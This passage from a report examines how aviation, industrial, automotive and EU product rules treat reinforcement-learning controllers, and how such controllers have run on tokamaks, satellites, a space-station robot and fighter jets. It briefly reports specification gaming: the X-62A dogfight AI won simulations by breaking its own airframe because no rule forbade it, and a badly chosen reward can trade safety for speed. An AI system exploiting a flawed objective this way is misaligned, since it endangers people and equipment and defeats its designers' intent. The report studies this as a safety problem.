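EASA also managed a two-year research project, described in its *Artificial Intelligence*, in which Airbus Protect and two partners looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. The project covered generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative. According to Werner and colleagues, EASA sets objectives for learning assurance but gives no guidelines on which tools or methods to use. An applicant is therefore free to offer a proof but can't know in advance how much weight EASA will give it.

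Reinforcement learning fits this scheme badly because it has no fixed set of labelled readings to check. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that, in Proposed Issue 03, EASA asks developers to manage the "scenarios" that shape a system as well as its data. For the cart, the scenarios would come from the simulator, so engineers would have to show that the simulated brakes and track represent the real ones. Premise 4 requires the same comparison between model and reality. Engineers would also need to check the reward, because a poorly chosen one can produce a policy that drives faster but collides more often, even when the scenarios are complete and realistic.

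Explainability is a further requirement. EASA expects developers and certifiers to understand a system well enough to justify its behaviour. Where full understanding isn't achievable, Bezzecchi and colleagues say, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. A guard is an obvious candidate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Proving that a policy is safe would not meet this objection if nobody could understand how the policy makes decisions.

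### The FAA's case-by-case approach

In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA starts from its existing rules, which require any aircraft system to do its job without introducing an unacceptable hazard. It adds new methods only where the old ones prove inadequate, and it has not proposed general rules for AI. The FAA acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that this assumption doesn't carry over easily to AI.

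One of the FAA's principles is to treat AI as a computer, not a person. The designer stays responsible for what the system does, and the FAA worries that describing software as a colleague makes that responsibility unclear. The FAA is therefore unlikely to accept a learned policy based on something like a flying test, whatever the merits of the argument that regulators already license pilots whose brains nobody can inspect.

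In practice, an applicant and the FAA write an issue paper, which records how one project will show that it meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of a small neural network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The two sides then agreed what evidence would be enough. They deliberately chose an easy case, because the function is only advisory and sits at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety. The FAA made no allowance for the network being a small part of a larger system.

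For applications like this, the FAA has described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions
- expected error in service
- the level of statistical confidence in the outputs
- sensitivity, or how much a small change in the input changes the output
- completeness of the data

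A proof would be excellent evidence about sensitivity, because it covers the worst case, whereas a test covers only a sample of cases. It could also establish some facts about behaviour outside the intended conditions, for example that the cart brakes whenever the speed reading is impossibly high. Precision and expected error are harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because they compare each output with a known right answer, and the cart's network has none. An engineer could instead measure how often the cart collides, but that is a property of the closed loop and would need its own requirement.

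The FAA has objected that the new joint standard for machine learning focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the finished component. This objection is close to premise 2, which bases confidence on a controller's behaviour rather than on how it was developed. Proofs about a frozen policy would therefore seem to suit the FAA's approach better than EASA's, even though EASA has studied them more. But no public decision yet shows the FAA accepting a proof in place of other evidence for a learned flight controller.

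### The joint standard for machine learning

Aviation authorities usually rely on standards written by industry, such as DO-178C for software. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gives June 2026 as the planned publication date. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the text as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

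The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning in systems that don't learn in service, and only up to level C, which corresponds to "major" failures. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. They plan to add reinforcement learning in a second issue. EUROCAE says a separate report on how reinforcement learning differs from what the standard covers is due on 30 June 2027.

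The level C limit applies to the component and not to the whole system, so a learned component could still be part of a system whose failure would bring down an aircraft. ARP4754, the existing standard for developing aircraft systems, lets a function whose failure would be catastrophic combine a level A part with an independent level C part. A conventional guard at level A and a network at level C would fit that pattern, which Sha's flight control example also follows. The manufacturer would have to show that the two parts are independent. If the cart's guard and network read the same distance sensor, one stuck reading could make both fail.

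EASA likewise will initially accept no machine-learning component at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that being part of a larger system doesn't by itself reduce the rigour a component needs. The safety assessment has to justify any lower level. This condition is sensible, and a well-designed guard should be able to meet it. A proof about the network alone doesn't help, because the published limits contain no provision for raising the ceiling from level C to level A on the basis of a proof.

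Excluding reinforcement learning by name is harder to defend. The collision-avoidance networks count as supervised learning because they learned from a table, even though an optimisation program produced that table. A developer could also train a policy by reinforcement learning, record its commands in a million states, and train a second network to imitate them. The second network would count as supervised learning, but it might give the same command as the original policy in nearly every state. If premise 2 is right, there is no reason to treat the two differently. The committee can reply that its objectives concern data, and that it has no tested way to judge a reward or a simulator. In that case it should scrutinise the second network too, because the network's labels are only as good as the policy that produced them.

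EUROCAE lists "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" among the things that set AI apart from other avionics software, whereas Bezzecchi and colleagues write that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The second description fits a frozen network better. This matters because anyone who thinks such a network is inherently random will see little point in a proof about it.

| Aviation document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
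|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Not yet fully addressed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed 12 August 2026 | Included |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed March 2026, responses still awaited in September | Left for later |
| FAA roadmap | First version, 2024 | No separate rules |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Excluded |
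| EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | Its subject |

### Industrial plant

IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, grades safety functions by integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Its second edition, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The entry covers only AI that decides how to respond to faults, and "not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique anyway has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. It is therefore not a general ban on AI, though people sometimes cite it as one. IEC 61508 also recommends formal verification for safety-critical software, according to the catalogue entry for a draft specification from ISO/IEC (2025) on verifying AI systems. However, that recommendation was written for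 conventional programs and does not establish how much a proof about a trained network is worth.

A learned controller can avoid most of these difficulties if it doesn't perform a safety function. IEC 61508 distinguishes the control system, which runs the plant, from the safety systems that step in when something goes wrong. A manufacturer can leave the control system out of the safety assessment, but then may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, even if the true rate is lower.

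Suppose the tolerable collision rate for the cart is one in 100 million hours. If its network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours, the cart meets that rate as long as the guard fails to respond to no more than one such mistake in 1,000. The manufacturer needs evidence for the network's figure, and by the 3/*n* rule about 300,000 hours without a dangerous mistake, including any the guard caught, would provide it.

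This calculation does not work for a policy that relies heavily on its guard, as Yun and colleagues' quadrotor policy did. The guard would be acting all the time and would have to meet the whole target of one failure in 100 million hours by itself. IEC 61508 also allows this, but the guard's hardware and software would need a much higher integrity level. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to train policies that seldom need correcting.

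More recent documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. In some uses, AI carries out all or part of the safety function. In others, it is outside the function but can still affect it, for example by triggering it more often. A further category covers AI that can't affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two well enough. A guarded policy belongs in one of the last two categories, depending on how often the guard has to act. TR 5469 imposes no requirements, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to.

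### Road vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in cars. It supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Most of a learned controller's mistakes fall under ISO 21448. For example, the cart's network could accelerate towards the barrier without any malfunction because its training included few wet tracks.

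ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument, so a proof would serve as evidence for particular claims, much as it does in a safety case built with AMLAS-RL. For example, the proof could show that a planner keeps the RSS following distance in every modelled situation, but other evidence would have to show that the camera system detects the car in front.

### European product law

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI across the economy. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under certain other EU laws. The maker must then manage risks, control data quality, keep records, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These duties were originally due to apply to such AI from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the EU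 amended the timetable in 2026.

The Act doesn't mention formal proof, but it lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It also permits a system to keep learning in service. The system doesn't need a new assessment after each change if the maker described the expected changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. For the cart, a maker could perhaps declare that the network's weights will change every night but that the guard will not. The induction proof would cover every one of those changes, which no amount of testing could do. This is one of the few places in current law where a guard's guarantee could have that advantage over testing.

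Aircraft makers won't be able to use this provision directly, because the Act applies to aviation through Article 108, which requires EU aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA has proposed rules in response. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, which is one reason reinforcement learning has to wait. EASA's ban on learning in service is thus stricter than the law it implements.

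The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and carries out a safety function. The maker must also ensure that a self-evolving control system never takes the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at any time. Changes that the machine makes to its own settings must not lead to danger, even while it is learning.

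"Self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning, but it's debatable whether the term covers a frozen network, which evolved only during training. The question largely doesn't arise for the guarded cart, because its safety function is a few lines of ordinary arithmetic and the network isn't a safety component. The limit on movement space is also close to a formal specification. The cart's guard enforces the property "never beyond this line", and a maker could offer the proof of that property to show that the cart complies.

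### How the positions compare

| Body or law | Learning in service | Proof about a network | Run-time guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Not allowed under its proposed rules | Under study as supporting evidence | Monitors under study, extra safety measures expected where insight is limited |
| FAA | Left to research | Open to negotiation in each project | Judged under existing system safety rules |
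| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Excluded | Doesn't lift the limit of level C | Can justify a lower level for the network if independent |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | AI for fault correction not recommended from SIL 2 | Recommends formal verification for conventional software | Can carry most or all of the risk reduction |
| AI Act | Allowed within changes declared in advance | Not mentioned | Backup and fail-safe plans named as a route to robustness |
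| Machinery Regulation | Allowed within limits, with independent assessment of safety components | Not mentioned | Limits on task and movement required |

None of these bodies treats a formal guarantee as sufficient for approval, so none has adopted the strong reading of the argument. The weak reading is compatible with all their positions, although most have not yet said how much weight they would give a proof about a network. Guards are in a better position because regulators can judge them under existing rules.

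EASA has also accepted the principle behind guards in its discussion of AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. It says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A guard verifies a policy's commands in much the same way, but only against the guard's own specification and within a tenth of a second.

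The maker of the guarded cart would therefore face much more work in aviation than in a factory. In a factory, it could put the guard through an ordinary IEC 61508 assessment and treat the network as part of the control system. For an aircraft, it would have to negotiate a special condition with EASA or an issue paper with the FAA, and the first standard written for machine learning would not cover its network.

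## Where learned controllers have been allowed to operate

Learned controllers have flown fighter jets, turned a satellite and held fusion plasmas in place, without the certification that EASA or the FAA would require for an airliner. Such cases are still rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers, of which only three report tests in orbit, from two demonstrations.

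### Cooling data centres

Google's data centres come closest to routine use of a learned controller. From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings to the operators. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that the system now controlled the cooling directly. According to ITOps Times, it reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. Packt reports that the data centre's own control system checks the actions before carrying them out, that the AI system has eight safety mechanisms, and that energy savings average about 30%.

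ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* calls Google's cooling system reinforcement learning and says that a person can take over. The system is a borderline case because it compares predictions and picks the best option, which is not quite a learned policy. The stakes are also fairly low. A bad command might overheat some servers, but cooling changes slowly enough for operators to react. Google was running its own buildings, so it could approve the change itself.

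### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so nobody could take over from a failing controller in time. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) introduced a controller that learned to command all of a tokamak's control coils, and others have since tried the idea on larger machines.

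Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for the American DIII-D tokamak, each in less than 24 hours on a small computer cluster. The policy reads magnetic sensors and commands 18 coils 4,000 times a second. It took over near the end of a discharge (one pulse of plasma), so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' experiments. A separate conventional loop that controls the plasma's height could stay on. In one test, the operators switched it off while the policy was running, and the quality of control did not change.

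In the same test, the heating was stronger than in the discharge used for training, and the outer edge of the plasma moved significantly closer to the wall. Policies trained with a different treatment of temperature and density did better, usually keeping the plasma's centre within 0.7 centimetres of its target. The accuracy figures come from the last tenth of a second of control in each of 11 discharges, only about a second in total.

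The most recent case is on EXL-50U, a tokamak built by the Chinese company ENN. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a learned policy control the plasma's height during parts of more than ten discharges, and the plasma stayed stable throughout these periods. In seven representative discharges, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with the conventional controller, and the policy used less coil effort.

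Testing the learned policy on EXL-50U was reasonable because the laboratory already had frequent failures. Losing control of the plasma's height can put severe electromagnetic loads on the machine and threaten its structure. Of 251 recent discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Loss of height control caused 77% of those disruptions, which is about 29% of all discharges. Ten successful runs would rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, and only if the policy had controlled each discharge from start to finish.

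### A satellite and a free-flying robot

One of the two demonstrations in orbit used InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite developed by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the satellite by changing the speed of three internal wheels. During training they varied the orbit and the satellite's mass distribution. On 30 October 2025 the policy made its first turn in orbit, taking 114 seconds to settle within 1 degree of the target on every axis.

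In two sessions that December, the policy settled within 1 degree on all 13 turns. The satellite's conventional controller did so on five of 13 comparable turns, but its designers had needed only 17-degree accuracy and had put little effort into tuning it.

The policy ran inside a "Safety Cage", which limited the speed of two wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third to 700. A separate monitor would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second. The satellite could then tumble safely because the solar panels on all its long sides would still collect enough power. No session could last more than 15 minutes. The first tests ran over a live link while the satellite passed above a ground station, but later ones ran unsupervised.

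The wheel limits also allow a simple calculation that holds whatever the network does. By conservation of angular momentum, bringing the first wheel from rest to 1,500 revolutions per minute turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second. The satellite is much easier to turn about its long axis, where 700 revolutions per minute would produce about 24 degrees per second, so it still needs the monitor on that axis.

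Unlike the simulated wheels, the real ones sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and their sensors reported sudden jumps in speed that had not happened. In one session, the turns took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation, but the policy still reached its target every time. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) says that a German federal ministry funded the project with about €430,000 and that the German Space Agency managed it.

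The other demonstration took place inside the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube-shaped NASA robot that moves by blowing air with fans. The team, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, trained its policy in simulation with varied targets and masses. NASA's procedure then required ground tests with an identical robot that glides across a granite table.

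The policy performed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including two attempts to dock. During the first attempt, the position error passed a set limit, and the robot's software automatically switched to the conventional controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started the second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its position, but they could not establish the cause.

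This is a Simplex system working as intended, on a robot that can safely stop in mid-air. The learned policy was less accurate than the conventional controller it replaced, and Chapin and colleagues leave verifiable safety guarantees to future research.

### Fighter aircraft

The best-known trials used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies for research. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by the US military's research agency, DARPA, reports that AI software first controlled the aircraft in December 2022. ACE was DARPA's air combat programme. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights up to September 2023, the month the aircraft flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the 21 flights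 came before the dogfights.

According to the magazine, the AI learned by running "billions" of simulations with rewards for good decisions. It consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so it could win by breaking its own aircraft. This is a good example of an incomplete specification, and the developers added the missing rule before the live dogfights.

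The X-62A also has safeguards that do not depend on the AI. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them in its analysis of a hypothetical test. The aircraft keeps experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover. Automatic "safety trips" disconnect an experimental controller that breaks the limits and restore normal F-16 handling. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) adds that the pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently but never had to in the dogfights, although the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

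In a similar trial in Sweden, Saab and Helsing put an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter, under a contract from the country's defence procurement agency, FMV. Helsing (2025), which developed Centaur, says it used self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself. Saab's press release, published by Joint Forces News as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), reports three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot was aboard, ready to take over, and that the opponent was another crewed Gripen.

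Saab presents the trial as proof that it can update the Gripen's software quickly without ignoring safety requirements. This suggests that Centaur was kept separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flyable, though the pilot was the clearest protection.

### A guard with a proof, and a human pilot

The X-62A has also flown with a formally derived guard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested it on five flights in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The guard supervised a human pilot, whom the team had told to break the limits, rather than a learned policy.

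The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The guard continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now, and calculates the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e<sup>−β*h*</sup>

The constant β sets how sharply the guard intervenes. Far from any limit, *h* is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. At the limit, *h* is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Singletary and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits.

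The guard held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly out of that band, and it kept the aircraft out of restricted airspace. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The guard had limited the command correctly, but the model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands.

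*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related guard worked in simulation when applied to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly the X-62A. The aircraft has actually flown with learned policies and with a formally derived guard, but the published flights did not combine them.

### What the permissions relied on

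| System | Trials reported | Automatic protection | Could a person step in? | Who allowed or commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Regular use in several centres | Local control system checks actions | Yes | Google |
| DIII-D | At least 11 discharges | Separate height control, optional | No, too fast | The laboratory |
| EXL-50U | More than ten discharges | Conventional control outside the test period | No, too fast | ENN |
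| InnoCube | At least 14 turns | Safety Cage | In early tests | The satellite's operators |
| Astrobee | Eight manoeuvres | Switch to conventional controller | Yes | NASA |
| X-62A | 21 flights or more | Restricted flight conditions and safety trips | Yes | US Air Force and DARPA |
| Gripen E | Three flights | Probably separate flight software | Yes | FMV |

None of the seven cases relied on a formal guarantee about the policy, as far as the published accounts show. The cooling system, InnoCube, Astrobee and the X-62A each had an automatic layer that could block or replace the policy. People could take over control of the cooling system, Astrobee and both fighters. The tokamak experiments depended mainly on short test periods and on machines that already survive frequent failures. Only the later InnoCube sessions relied on the automatic layer without a supervisor, and InnoCube is a small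 satellite that is safe when it does nothing.

Premise 3 is that engineers can obtain guarantees about useful learned policies. The trials give fairly good evidence that learned policies can be useful. Policies trained in simulation worked on real hardware, and some matched or beat the conventional controller. The trials also show that guards are practical, since Astrobee's backup took over exactly when it should have. But they provide almost no direct evidence that anyone can obtain a formal guarantee for a policy worth deploying. This doesn't count strongly against the premise, because an experiment with a pilot aboard doesn't need a proof, so its organisers had little reason to obtain one.

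### From experimental permission to certification

An AI's safe dogfights in the X-62A are not enough evidence for a regulator to let one fly an airliner. Even if the AI had controlled the aircraft for a full hour on each of its 21 flights, 21 hours without an accident would support only the claim that it fails less than about once every seven hours. The flights also tested a series of different systems, because the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to Kohler, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that they sometimes revised the flight control software within a day.

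The protection around a policy also makes its safety record hard to interpret. An accident-free trial shows that the policy, the automatic limits and the pilots were safe together. Lu and colleagues likewise attribute spacecraft safety to the complete system, and they want researchers to report every intervention and how much authority the policy had. The statement that the pilots never took over is useful evidence about the X-62A's AI, but it leaves out any commands that an automatic limit corrected first.

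Organisers also rightly choose favourable conditions. The test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed would take place only in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic nearby. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. An airline would routinely meet bad weather, faulty sensors and unexpected traffic. Its passengers, unlike a test pilot, would not have agreed to take part in an experiment.

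To get an experimental permission, the organisers have to show that the test will be acceptably safe even if the policy fails. They can rely on a pilot, a time limit or empty airspace to do this. A certificate for routine service requires the manufacturer to show that the system is safe without those precautions, or that they can stay in place permanently.

Trials are much better evidence for premise 4, because they show where a model is wrong. InnoCube's engineers learned that its wheels can fail to respond to commands for 20 seconds. Singletary and colleagues measured how far the load on the X-62A overshoots, and suggest either a better model of the aircraft's response or an extra margin on the commanded load. For example, if the overshoot never exceeds half a g, a guard that limits the command to 3.5 g would keep the real load from exceeding 4 g.
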